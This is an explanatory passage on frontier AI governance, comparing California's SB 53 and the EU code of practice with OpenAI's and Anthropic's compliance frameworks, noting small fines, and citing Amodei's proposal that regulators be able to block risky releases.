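California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance that puts it into practice and how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors of a large lab therefore can't easily claim they weren't told about a danger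 its staff had reported.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to decide who is responsible for managing each serious risk, who monitors it and who oversees the people managing it. A board committee could provide that oversight. Companies must also give all these people enough staff, money and information. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but signing is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. If the OpenAI committee has no dedicated staff, the code's rule on resources may matter more than its rule on who is responsible.

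Neither set of rules requires the full board to vote on a release, and labs can limit what they promise. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as including practices that go beyond current law. Not For Private Gain objects that the new framework leaves out some of the most important of those practices, including the commitment to stop developing a model once it reaches critical capabilities. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic likewise wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. A lab that broke its stricter voluntary promise might therefore face no penalty under SB 53.

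The penalties are also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed, while Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of that size would not persuade a board to delay a valuable model, though the publicity might. Amodei has proposed letting regulators, who would lose no revenue by stopping a model, block both releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk.
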